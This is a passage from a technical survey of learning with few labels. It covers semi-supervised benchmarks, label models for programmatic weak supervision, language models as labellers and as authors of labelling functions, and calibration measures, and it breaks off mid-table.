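Better pretraining has since made pseudo-labels less important. In *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning*, Silva, Pedrini and Ramírez Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a Base-sized transformer and reached 69.5, 78.4 and 84.2 percent accuracy with 1, 10 and 100 percent of the labels. The 10 percent result is only 1.3 points below Semi-ViT's, and it uses no pseudo-labels. In their results, the method beats DINO, an older pretraining method, by 5.1 points with 1 percent of the labels, 2.1 with 10 percent and 0.6 with all of them, so the quality of pretraining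 matters most when labels are few.

*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) reports similar results for a convolutional network. The network reached 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels and 82.9 percent with half. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.3 and 76.0 percent. Five times as many labels added 3.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

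Labels take more work in segmentation, where the annotator marks which parts of a photograph belong to which object. The usual score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, with 100 as a perfect match. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) collects results on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 1,464 labelled training images. A supervised network scored 73.5 with all of them and 55.3 with an eighth of them (183). UniMatch, a semi-supervised method, fell much less, from 81.2 to 77.2. A similar method that started from the pretrained model DINOv2 averaged 86.2 with 183 labels, higher than any listed method without such a model scored with all 1,464.

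### When the curve goes flat

Oberman (2026) froze a pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on its representations of CIFAR-10 images. With about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels (4 percent), accuracy reached 90.1 percent, matching the figure reported for that network. Accuracy had almost stopped rising well before he used all the labels. A linear probe did about as well as a classifier that also used the augmentation graph. He attributes this to pretraining, which he says had already captured what the graph could add.

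This ceiling comes from the frozen representation, since other methods do better on the same task. FixMatch, which trains the whole network, reaches about 95 percent with 250 labels. A flat curve means that more labels won't improve the current classifier, but a different method might do better.

### Unlabelled images or a pretrained model

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for FixMatch and similar methods with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph from the class names alone, and it classified 66.7 percent of ImageNet images correctly without any labels. Prompt tuning, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the text input that represents each class, raised this to between 73 and 74 percent with 2 percent of the labels. FixMatch reached 71.5 percent with 10 percent of the labels.

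The order was usually reversed on the tiny photographs in CIFAR. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, FixMatch reached 77.4 percent and the better of two prompt-tuning methods 70.1 percent. CLIP needs larger images, and enlarging small ones distorts them. When the researchers reduced the photographs in another collection, STL-10, from 96 to 16 pixels across, CLIP's accuracy without labels fell from 97.4 to 49.3 percent. The comparison also reflects more than labels, because CLIP uses a different network from the one behind the published FixMatch results and learned from captions that contain much of the information a label would.

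Unlabelled images are less useful when many of them belong to none of the classes. In another test, Lv and colleagues gave FixMatch 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 but took the unlabelled ones from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. FixMatch reached 78.9 percent accuracy, well below what it achieves with 250 labels and unlabelled images from CIFAR-10. Prompt tuning, which does not use the unlabelled images, reached 92.3 percent.

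Unlabelled images can still help a pretrained model when labels are extremely scarce. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a semi-supervised method with a similar one that uses no unlabelled data. The semi-supervised method's advantage fell from 10.9 points to 7.1, 2.7, 1.3 and 0.3 as the number of labels per class increased. With one label per class, it did about as well as the other method did with four.

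### Six datasets and twelve settings

Zhang, Mai and colleagues ran a broader test on six harder datasets, each with two settings that differed in the number of labels per class. They argued that the usual benchmarks had become too easy, since a linear probe on a frozen DINOv2 model already scores 91.7 percent on CIFAR-10 with few labels.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Labels in total | Labelled fraction |
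|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | Type of texture | 47 | 3,008 | 141 or 282 | 4.7% or 9.4% |
| SUN397 | Type of scene | 397 | 49,601 | 1,191 or 2,382 | 2.4% or 4.8% |
| Resisc45 | Type of landscape from above | 45 | 20,160 | 45 or 90 | 0.2% or 0.4% |
| Retinopathy | Stage of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 36,825 | 200 or 400 | 0.5% or 1.1% |
| Clevr-C | Number of objects in an artificial image | 8 | 56,000 | 80 or 160 | 0.1% or 0.3% |
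| KITTI | Distance to a vehicle | 4 | 5,416 | 20 or 40 | 0.4% or 0.7% |

Only the second DTD setting is close to a tenth, so most of the study concerns much smaller fractions.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two techniques that add a small number of new parameters and leave most of the original model unchanged. Adjusting all the parameters gave lower average accuracy, both with labelled images alone and with each of the four semi-supervised methods. These were FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and FineSSL, which is newer and designed for pretrained models. The next table gives the average accuracy over the twelve settings, in percent.

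| Method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-training, one model's pseudo-labels | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Self-training, four models' pseudo-labels | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

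The four semi-supervised methods beat fine-tuning on labelled images in only 3 of 16 comparisons, all with CLIP. With DINOv2, they lowered the average by 3 to 8 points.

The last row shows the combined self-training from the previous section. Fine-tuning each of the two pretrained models with each of the two techniques gives four models, which vote on the class of each unlabelled image. If three vote for "forest" and one for "meadow", the pseudo-label is 75 percent forest and 25 percent meadow. The method has no confidence threshold. Combined self-training added about 5 to 10 points to the average.

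Self-training with a single model's pseudo-labels changed the average by −3.1 to +1.1 points, so most of the benefit came from combining models. Developers might get some of that benefit without unlabelled images by combining the four models' votes on each new case, but they would have to run all four every time.

The averages combine datasets with very different results. On Resisc45 with two labels per class, all four semi-supervised methods improved on labelled-only fine-tuning with both CLIP and DINOv2. SoftMatch raised accuracy from 72.1 to 83.7 percent with CLIP and LoRA, and FineSSL raised it from 63.1 to 87.4 percent with DINOv2 and LoRA. Semi-supervised training was riskier with one label per class. FixMatch lowered CLIP's accuracy from 59.5 to 47.6 percent, while SoftMatch raised it to 78.7 percent.

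On KITTI, using unlabelled images greatly reduced accuracy. With ten labels per class, DINOv2 with LoRA reached 71.7 percent from the labelled images alone, while the four semi-supervised methods scored between 27.9 and 42.9 percent. With five labels per class, FixMatch scored 14.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from picking one of the four classes at random.

The cluster assumption probably explains this. Aerial photographs of forests look alike and differ from those of harbours, so clusters of aerial photographs largely match the classes. Two photographs of the same street may be nearly identical even if the car ahead is close in one and distant in the other, so pseudo-labels based on overall appearance would often be wrong.

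The DTD setting with 9.4 percent of the labels falls between these extremes. With CLIP, all four semi-supervised methods improved on labelled-only fine-tuning by about 2 to 5 points, but with DINOv2 only some did. The combined pseudo-labels added about 6 to 8 points in all four cases.

### Text and tables

Unlabelled data also seems to help with text. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions* (2026) tested several methods on news articles and reviews, using 100 labelled texts and from zero to 20,000 unlabelled ones. Results generally improved for all the methods as unlabelled texts were added, including methods built on BERT, a pretrained language model. This is again a test with very few labels, about 25 per class for the four news categories.

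Evidence is thinner for tables such as German Credit. *Table Foundation Models* (2025) notes that methods based on decision trees have an advantage on such data because their assumptions suit it. Pretrained models may bring gains on small and medium-sized tables, and fine-tuned language models do best with very few examples.

The best-known pretrained model for tables is TabPFN, which takes the labelled rows and the new rows together as input and outputs predictions without separate training. Its developers claim that it beats all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 examples, a range that easily includes the 80 labelled rows from German Credit. But beating other methods with 80 labels would not show how much accuracy the missing 720 labels would have added. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the model to statisticians, describes cases where it outperformed specialised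 semi-supervised methods. Those cases involved estimating parameters, such as a population average, so they are weak evidence about classification.

### Why published results can look too good

Many experiments train on few labels but tune the method on far more. Oliver, Odena and colleagues drew attention to this in their 2018 paper *Realistic evaluation of deep semi-supervised learning algorithms*. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80 percent, an estimate from 5,000 labelled examples is typically off by about 0.6 points, so developers can see which of two settings is slightly better. An estimate from 100 examples is typically off by 4 points, so the choice between similar settings is mostly luck.

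Zhang and colleagues tuned settings without labels and also recorded the best test accuracy that any setting achieved. For CLIP with LoRA on Retinopathy, with 80 labels per class and no unlabelled training data, their chosen setting scored 42.2 percent and the best setting scored 58.2 percent. A paper that selected settings by test accuracy would have reported the higher figure, which a project without the test labels could not count on reaching. Across all their experiments, their choice fell an average of 2.6 points short of the best setting, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice.

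With LoRA, they considered up to 24 combinations of settings for labelled-only fine-tuning but only three learning rates for the semi-supervised methods, so their comparison was somewhat uneven. This matters on KITTI, where the labelled-only score with DINOv2 and ten labels per class fell from 71.7 to 54.0 percent when they fixed LoRA at its smaller size. That is still nearly twice SoftMatch's 27.9 percent, so uneven tuning alone does not explain SoftMatch's lower score.

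*Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports the test accuracy of the best of ten configurations on ImageNet with 1 and 10 percent of the labels. If that configuration was chosen by its test accuracy, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. Reporting the average over several settings is more cautious. Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) did this with five learning rates in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*.

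A weak baseline can also exaggerate a method's value. In *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders*, a vision transformer reached 56.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, 9.2 points more than the same kind of network with supervised training. Much of that gain was possible only because the supervised transformer did so badly. FixMatch reaches about 95 percent with a twentieth as many labels.

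The comparison can also understate the accuracy lost when the fully labelled baseline is a weaker model. Cai and colleagues report that their Huge network with 1 percent of the labels matches Inception-v4, an older network, with all of them, and infer a hundredfold saving in annotation. But the Huge network is 6.9 points more accurate when it too has all the labels, so developers who can use it would still gain from more labels.

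Benchmarks also tend to give every class the same number of labels. To select 80 images of each of the five stages of eye disease, someone must already know the stage of many more than 400 patients. A real project that labels patients at random will get many labels for common stages and few for rare ones.

Finally, test images can end up in the training data. STL-10, a dataset made for this kind of research, has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled training images. Yann, Zhang and Xing (2025), in *SemiOccam*, found that 7,545 training images were exact copies of test images. All 5,000 labelled images remained after they removed the copies, so the copies must have been among the unlabelled images. (They report 90,455 remaining unlabelled images, 2,000 fewer than subtraction gives, so the exact number of copies is uncertain.) The test labels did not leak, but semi-supervised methods could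 train on many of the images later used to test them. It is unclear how much this raised published accuracies.

### What decides whether a tenth is enough

The number of labels per class matters more than the percentage of data labelled. Lv and colleagues list FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 51.2 percent with 4 labels per class, 71.7 percent with 25 and 77.4 percent with 100. The first 21 extra labels per class added over 20 points, and the next 75 added fewer than 6. When a tenth of a dataset is labelled, further labels may therefore add little accuracy if the dataset is large but much more if it is small.

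The number of labels can be misleading if many of them describe the same individual. Lautenschlager and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten types of zebrafish embryo, including normal ones, dead ones and several with developmental defects. Their training set had 135,484 images of 3,368 embryos, about 40 per embryo. Five percent of the labels covered nearly 7,000 images but only about 168 embryos, fewer than 17 per type on average.

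In the same study, accuracy depended on which images were used for pretraining. With 5 percent of the labels, a network without pretraining reached 45.7 percent accuracy. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs raised this to 58.8 percent, and pretraining on unlabelled embryo images instead raised it to 70.2 percent. Pretraining on ImageNet first and then on embryos gave 66.8 percent, so adding the photographs did not help. With half the labels, the network pretrained on embryos reached 88.0 percent, close to the 89.9 percent of a supervised network trained on all of them.

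Even after pretraining on the right images, the representations grouped the embryo images mainly by microscope rather than by type of embryo, much like the X-rays from two hospitals in the earlier example. The types were reasonably well separated only within each microscope's images, but fine-tuning on the labels could still use that separation.

Class imbalance raises the number of labels needed. If a disease affects 1 percent of patients, developers must label about 4,000 randomly chosen patients to find 40 who have it. A tenth of a 10,000-patient dataset would contain only about 10 such patients. Lv and colleagues argue that pretrained models handle imbalance well because they can learn a class from few examples, but the labelled data must still include those examples.

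Some tasks remain hard even with many labels per class. On Resisc45, Zhang and colleagues reached 87 percent accuracy across 45 types of landscape with two labels per class. On Retinopathy, which has only five classes, each a stage of an eye disease, none of their methods exceeded 57 percent with the settings they chose, even with 80 labels per class. A pretrained model has already learned to represent the differences between landscapes, but the stages of the disease can differ by a few small spots on the retina.

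## Labels from rules, crowds and language models

Instead of using the unlabelled examples as they are, developers can give them weak labels from rules, crowd workers or language models. The most systematic way to do this is programmatic weak supervision, which has three steps:

1. The developers write labelling functions, which vote or abstain on each example.
2. A label model estimates how accurate each function is, usually without any trusted labels, and combines the votes into one label or probability per example.
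3. A final classifier trains on the examples with their combined labels.

The third step matters because labelling functions use very little of each example. A set of functions for alcohol abuse might search discharge summaries for a dozen phrases and abstain when none appears. A classifier trained on the summaries they label can learn that other words, such as the names of drugs for withdrawal, often appear alongside those phrases. It can then classify summaries on which every function abstained.

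The result depends heavily on how well the functions are written. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) revised an existing set of functions for ChemProt, a dataset of sentences about how chemicals affect proteins. One old function searched for the letters "not", so it also matched "notable". The revision reduced the share of test examples that received a label from 86 to 81 percent, but raised the share of those labels that were correct from 55 to 63 percent.

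### From Dawid and Skene to Snorkel

The label model is much older than the other two steps. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers, such as doctors who assess the same patients, when nobody knows the true answers. Their algorithm can start from the majority vote. It computes each doctor's error rates as if the current labels were correct, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each class for each patient, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

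More accurate doctors get more weight. Suppose half the patients are ill, one doctor is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. If the first doctor judges a patient ill and the other two disagree, a majority vote gives "healthy". But the odds that the first doctor is right are 9 to 1, and the odds for each of the others are only 1.5 to 1. The combined odds that the patient is ill are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

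Multiplying odds like this is valid only if the doctors' errors are independent within each class. Dawid and Skene assumed this, and many later methods do too.

In 2016, Alexander Ratner and colleagues proposed data programming, which replaces human labellers with labelling functions that may abstain. A year later they presented Snorkel, the best-known system of this kind. FlyingSquid, from 2020, replaces repeated estimation with a direct formula applied to three labelling functions at a time.

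### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The formula is easiest to derive when the two classes are equally common. Let Y be the true class of an example, either +1 or −1. Three functions output votes λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, each +1 or −1, and never abstain. Function i is right with probability pᵢ in both classes.

The derivation uses aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a function that is always right, 0 for random guessing and −1 for a function that is always wrong. The product λᵢY is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is aᵢ. The developers cannot compute this average, because they do not know Y. They can multiply two votes, however, and since Y² = 1,

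λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y)

If the functions err independently given the class, the average of this product is the product of the averages. Write m₁₂ for the average of λ₁λ₂, which is the share of examples on which functions 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then:

m₁₂ = a₁a₂, m₁₃ = a₁a₃, m₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes a₂ and a₃:

a₁² = m₁₂m₁₃ / m₂₃

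For example, suppose the developers observe that functions 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of examples, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Function 1 therefore has a₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for function 2 and 70 percent for function 3. (If a function's accuracy differs between the classes, the developers subtract the product of the two functions' average votes from each m, and the formula then gives its average accuracy.)

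The square root could also be −0.8. Three functions with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would agree exactly as often, so we cannot tell from the votes alone which set of accuracies is correct. The same ambiguity arose in the blood test example, where the unlabelled results revealed the cut-off but not which side of it was ill. Developers usually resolve it by assuming that most functions are better than guessing.

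The formula also needs plenty of data and reasonably accurate functions. In a sample of 1,000 examples, functions 2 and 3 could easily agree on 60.5 percent instead of 62 percent, which would raise the estimate for function 1 from 90 to 93 percent. If function 2 or 3 were no more accurate than chance, m₂₃ would be zero and the formula would fail.

### When sources share their mistakes

Now suppose that functions 2 and 3 both search for "EtOH", so both mislabel many summaries that read "no history of EtOH abuse". Their accuracies are still 80 and 70 percent, but they agree on 80 percent of the examples instead of 62 percent, so m₂₃ is 0.60 instead of 0.24. Function 1's errors are still independent of theirs.

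| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if functions 2 and 3 share errors | 75% | 97% | 82% |

The formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so the best function now appears to be the worst. Function 1 disagrees with both of the others on a fifth of all examples. In these cases, the label model gives a probability of 98 percent to the label chosen by functions 2 and 3, although that label is right only about a third of the time. If function 3 were an exact copy of function 2, the model would estimate that both are always right.

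Developers with only three labelling functions cannot detect shared errors, because all three agreement rates are needed to estimate the three accuracies. Four functions give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so shared errors may make the estimates inconsistent. Some later label models try to learn which functions depend on each other.

Shared errors are a particular concern with language models, which may have learned from the same texts. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to find wrong reference answers in a collection of database queries. If each model writes a correct query 65 percent of the time, all four are wrong on about 1.5 percent of questions when their errors are independent, and on 35 percent when they always fail on the same questions. The researchers therefore chose models from different companies and combined several kinds of check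 on the models' answers.

On 298 hand-checked tasks, the system had an F1 score of 0.919, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of the four models. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. The label model may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also has a component that predicts which model to trust on each kind of query.

In other tests, label models often did no better than a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of combining votes on ChemProt, each followed by fine-tuning on 100 trusted labels. Majority vote reached 62.5 percent accuracy, Snorkel 61.7, Dawid and Skene's method 61.0 and FlyingSquid 60.6. The model reached 50.4 percent without weak labels, so adding them raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, while the choice of combining method changed it by less than 2.

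### How many trusted labels beat the weak ones

Weak labels are worth using only if they produce a better model than a modest number of trusted labels would. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that they rarely do. They noticed that methods for learning from weak labels usually relied on a large set of trusted labels for tuning, so they tested training a model on the trusted labels instead.

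The study used eight English text datasets with between 2 and 18 classes and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, in every experiment. When the weak-supervision methods were tuned without trusted labels, the resulting classifiers were barely better than the weak labels. The study then compared COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used trusted labels for tuning, with direct fine-tuning, which used the same labels for training and had its settings fixed in advance.

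COSINE outperformed direct fine-tuning when there were fewer than five trusted labels per class. Direct fine-tuning usually did better from about ten per class, or from 10 to 20 when the task was to classify the relation between two things named in a sentence. The hardest case was OntoNotes, where the model must find 18 kinds of name in running text. Direct fine-tuning needed 400 labelled sentences to outperform COSINE there, about 0.3 percent of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE used.

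Developers can also train on the weak labels and then fine-tune on the trusted ones. This helped with five trusted labels per class. With 50 per class, it improved on training with the trusted labels alone by less than 1 percent on six of the eight datasets. Trusted labels helped most when they contradicted the weak ones, and performance fell sharply when more than 70 percent of them agreed with the weak labels.

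Zhang and colleagues reproduced these results but thought the datasets were too easy. Most had only a few classes of similar size and required no special knowledge. They measured the crossover point, the number of trusted labels above which training on those labels alone beats the best method that also uses weak labels. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets but above 1,000 on two of their own, Banking77 (customers' questions to a bank, in 77 categories) and Amazon31 (product reviews, in 31 categories).

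The table shows test accuracy on Banking77, in percent.

| Trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Weak labels, then trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| About 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 |
| 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |

The last row corresponds to a labelled fraction of ten percent, since Banking77 has about 10,000 examples outside the test set. At that fraction, the weak labels add only 1.6 percentage points. On Amazon31 they add only 2.5 points with 363 trusted labels and 0.2 points with 5,805, so a high crossover point doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit.

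The two groups disagree partly because they count labels differently. Zhu and colleagues report labels per class, and Zhang and colleagues report the total. On Banking77, 1,000 labels are about 13 per class, close to the ten at which direct fine-tuning usually did better in Zhu and colleagues' study. In a dataset with two classes, ten per class is 20 labels in total.

The two groups also compared direct fine-tuning on the trusted labels with different methods. COSINE used those labels only for tuning, whereas the weakly trained model in the crossover comparison could also train on them. The second comparison is a harder test for trusted labels alone and is closer to what a sensible developer would do.

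Better labelling functions also raise the crossover point. After the ChemProt functions were revised, the crossover point measured by F1 rose from about 800 to about 1,600 trusted labels.

Uneven classes have a similar effect. Claude9, another of the new datasets, contains sentences from online terms of service, and the task is to find eight kinds of unfair clause. More than 90 percent of the sentences are harmless, so a random sample of 200 includes fewer than 20 unfair clauses. With 200 labelled sentences, accuracy was about 91 percent whether or not weak labels were added. But the average F1 over the nine classes, which counts rare classes as much as common ones, was 0.56 with weak labels and 0.35 without.

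The crossover points do not count the trusted labels used to write the labelling functions. For Banking77 and Amazon31, the developers studied 250 examples with trusted labels to write them. On Banking77, training on weak labels and then on 250 other trusted labels gave 75.2 percent accuracy, the same as training on 500 trusted labels alone. If the 250 labels used for writing the functions count towards the label budget, much of the advantage of weak labels disappears, unless the developers fine-tune on those 250 labels too. Zhu and colleagues add that people who can both judge the examples and write good rules are harder to find than annotators.

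However, developers can reuse the functions. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English, applied functions written for English, and trained classifiers in the original languages. They did not have to write any new functions, and the crossover points were above 1,000 in both languages.

A similar pattern appears in document search, where the task is to judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), small programs agreed more closely with the official judgements than a classifier that used the same few labels. But classifiers trained on 64 to 256 labels per topic agreed more closely than the programs did with 16 labels per topic.

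### Language models as labellers

The rules in these studies were mostly keyword searches. A language model can read the whole text and follow written instructions, so it should be a better source of cheap labels. Recent studies reach different conclusions about whether its labels are as good as human ones for training, mainly because the human labels used for comparison varied widely in quality.

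In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to find tweets about concrete security threats. Two experts had labelled each of 1,497 tweets, and the researchers had dropped every tweet on which the experts disagreed. Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, labelled another 11,451. Classifiers trained on the human labels had F1 scores between 0.935 and 0.954. Those trained on Llama's labels scored 1.1 to 2.3 points lower, although they had more than seven times as many examples. With equal numbers of labels, the classifiers trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher.

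Mixing both kinds of label into one training set gave a lower score than the human labels alone for three of the four classifiers. The 1,497 human labels made up only 12 percent of the mixture. Fine-tuning on them last, as Zhu and colleagues did, might have used them better, but the study did not test this.

By contrast, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments did better when trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 than on 3,800 human labels. The human labels cost $316, while the GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 plus about $6 to filter out comments on other subjects.

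Here, though, each human training label came from a single crowd worker, and the workers often disagreed about what counted as hostile. By the definitions used so far, these were also weak labels. The test labels were more reliable, because each was the majority view of at least three workers. An expert who relabelled 120 of them agreed with 88 percent. The two studies are therefore compatible, since one found language-model labels worse than labels that two experts agreed on, and the other found them better than a smaller number of labels from individual crowd workers.

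In financial reporting, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares models trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs of text and accounting rule with models trained on 4,930 pairs on which three language models all agreed. Their confidence intervals overlapped. The models trained on human labels were slightly better on rules that appeared in the training data, while those trained on the language models' labels were better on new rules. There were only 25 new rules, so the overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the two sources of labels are equally good.

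Language models can also replace the expert in active learning. In *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025), a classifier of Arabic customer reviews reached 93 percent accuracy with 450 labels from a language model or 700 from people. On another Arabic dataset, reaching 82 percent took 650 labels from a language model or 750 from people. Human labels sometimes led to slightly higher final accuracy.

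The instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 marked 30 percent of the TikTok comments as hostile when Hakimi and colleagues asked it a single overall question. When they used the crowd workers' two questions, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, the share fell to 22 percent. Only the two-question version produced the advantage over human labels. Llama 3.3 correctly labelled 90 percent of the tweets in Kurniawan and colleagues' own dataset but only 75 percent of those in an older one, perhaps because its instructions defined a threat more narrowly than the older dataset did.

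Developers can discover such problems only by comparing the model's labels with trusted ones. Kurniawan and colleagues used 1,000 trusted labels to choose among three language models, and Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 human-labelled comments for tuning and testing. Developers who train on cheap labels therefore still need trusted labels elsewhere, especially in a fairness audit, where a labeller that makes more mistakes about one group could create or hide a gap between groups.

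### Language models as authors of labelling functions

A language model can also write the labelling functions instead of labelling every example itself. Developers then pay for the model once, and they can read and correct its functions and run them on any number of examples. *DALL* (2026) describes a system in which people and language models specify functions by filling in a structured form, so nobody needs to write code.

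In early results, labelling functions written by language models often guessed instead of abstaining. In *ScriptoriumWS*, first presented in 2023, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's Codex for a function to detect spam comments on YouTube. Codex returned one that never abstains. It marks a comment as spam if it contains words such as "like", "share" or "watch", and as genuine otherwise. On film reviews, the human-written functions each labelled 24 percent of the examples on average and were right 70 percent of the time, while Codex's functions labelled 89 percent and were right 60 percent of the time.

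Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o after instructing it to act as an expert and giving it a small set of labelled examples. The last column of the table is the product of the first two numbers and shows how many of all the examples received a correct label.

| Dataset | Author of the functions | Examples labelled | Labels correct | Correctly labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
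| Amazon31 | People | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| Amazon31 | GPT-4o | 99% | 26% | 26% |
| Banking77 | People | 58% | 81% | 47% |
| Banking77 | GPT-4o | 98% | 62% | 61% |
| ChemProt | People | 82% | 70% | 57% |
| ChemProt | GPT-4o | 96% | 56% | 54% |
| Claude9 | People | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude9 | GPT-4o | 91% | 15% | 14% |

GPT-4o's functions correctly labelled more of Banking77 than the human-written ones did, although each label was less likely to be correct. On the legal clauses in Claude9, GPT-4o's functions failed completely. The result for the human-written functions on Claude9 is less impressive than it looks, because a function that labelled every sentence harmless would also be right more than 90 percent of the time.

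Newer systems use a few trusted labels to discard bad label functions. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had trusted labels for about 1.5 percent of each dataset. GPT-4.1 wrote keyword rules, and the researchers trained simple classifiers on random subsets of the trusted labels. These classifiers abstained when their confidence was low. The researchers removed the rules and classifiers that did poorly on the trusted labels and used Snorkel to combine the rest.

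The score for the combined labels was their F1 multiplied by the share of examples that received a label. On eight datasets, this score was 1 to 15 points higher than that of a small neural network trained on the trusted labels alone. DataSculpt, an earlier system in which a language model writes the labelling functions, scored below the small network on all eight.

A small network is a weak baseline. Lam and colleagues' labels scored 0.79 on film reviews with 375 trusted labels and 0.87 on Yelp reviews with 570. Zhang and colleagues simply fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 trusted labels and reached 87 percent accuracy on the same collection of film reviews and 95 percent on Yelp. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a pretrained model would have made better use of the trusted labels than the labelling functions did.

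### Confidence intervals for label probabilities

Many label models give each example a probability, and developers often train only on the labels with high probabilities. These probabilities can be very misleading, as the example of the shared "EtOH" search shows. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not assume independent errors and gives a range for the share of a class within any group of examples, such as all those with a predicted probability above 0.9. If the range for that group were 50 to 70 percent, developers would know not to treat its labels as correct.

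The method first counts exactly how often the labelling functions abstain or disagree with one another, which requires no trusted labels. In the experiments, it estimated their error rates from 100 trusted labels, with a margin for chance. It then reports the lowest and highest share of the class in the group across all assignments of class probabilities to the examples that fit these counts and estimates.

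Suppose a single function labels every discharge summary and marks 25 percent of them as alcohol abuse. It disagrees with 10 of 100 trusted labels, so its estimated error rate is 10 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. If it is wrong on at most 13 percent of all summaries, up to 13 of every 25 marked summaries could be wrong. The share of real cases among the marked summaries could be anywhere from 48 percent, if all the mistakes are among them, to 100 percent, if none are.

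More functions narrow the range. If two functions disagree on 5 percent of the examples, their error rates can differ by at most 5 points, so an estimate of one rate also limits the other. In Álvarez and colleagues' experiments, ranges based on a margin of one standard error always contained the true share, although in theory such a margin is too small about a third of the time.

The method also produces a probability for each example. The calibration error of these probabilities, which is 0 for perfect calibration, was the lowest or joint lowest of seven methods on six of eight datasets. On Yelp reviews it was 0.24, which is still large, compared with 0.40 for Snorkel and 0.45 for FlyingSquid. The comparison favours the new method because Snorkel and FlyingSquid did not use the 100 trusted labels.

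The ranges are wide when there are few functions or the group is small. If 5 percent of the discharge summaries belonged to minority patients, the single function's range for them would be 0 to 100 percent, because with an error rate of 13 percent, all of their labels could be wrong.

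## What few labels do to predicted probabilities

A classifier can become worse calibrated without becoming less accurate, because its accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If training raises a model's scores of 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers its scores of 0.3 to 0.1, every decision stays the same, but the probabilities may no longer match the observed frequencies. Many methods that learn from unlabelled data push scores towards 0 and 1 in this way, so a model trained on few labels can be nearly as accurate as a fully supervised one but much worse calibrated. This matters to a doctor who uses the probability to decide on further tests, and to an auditor who uses scores to help estimate gaps between groups.

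### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the examples into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with its share of positives, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) · |ȳₖ − s̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of examples in bin k, n is the total, ȳₖ is the share of positives in the bin and s̄ₖ is its average score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, so it needs no bins.

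The table applies both measures to 100 patients.

| Score | Patients | Positives | Share positive | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
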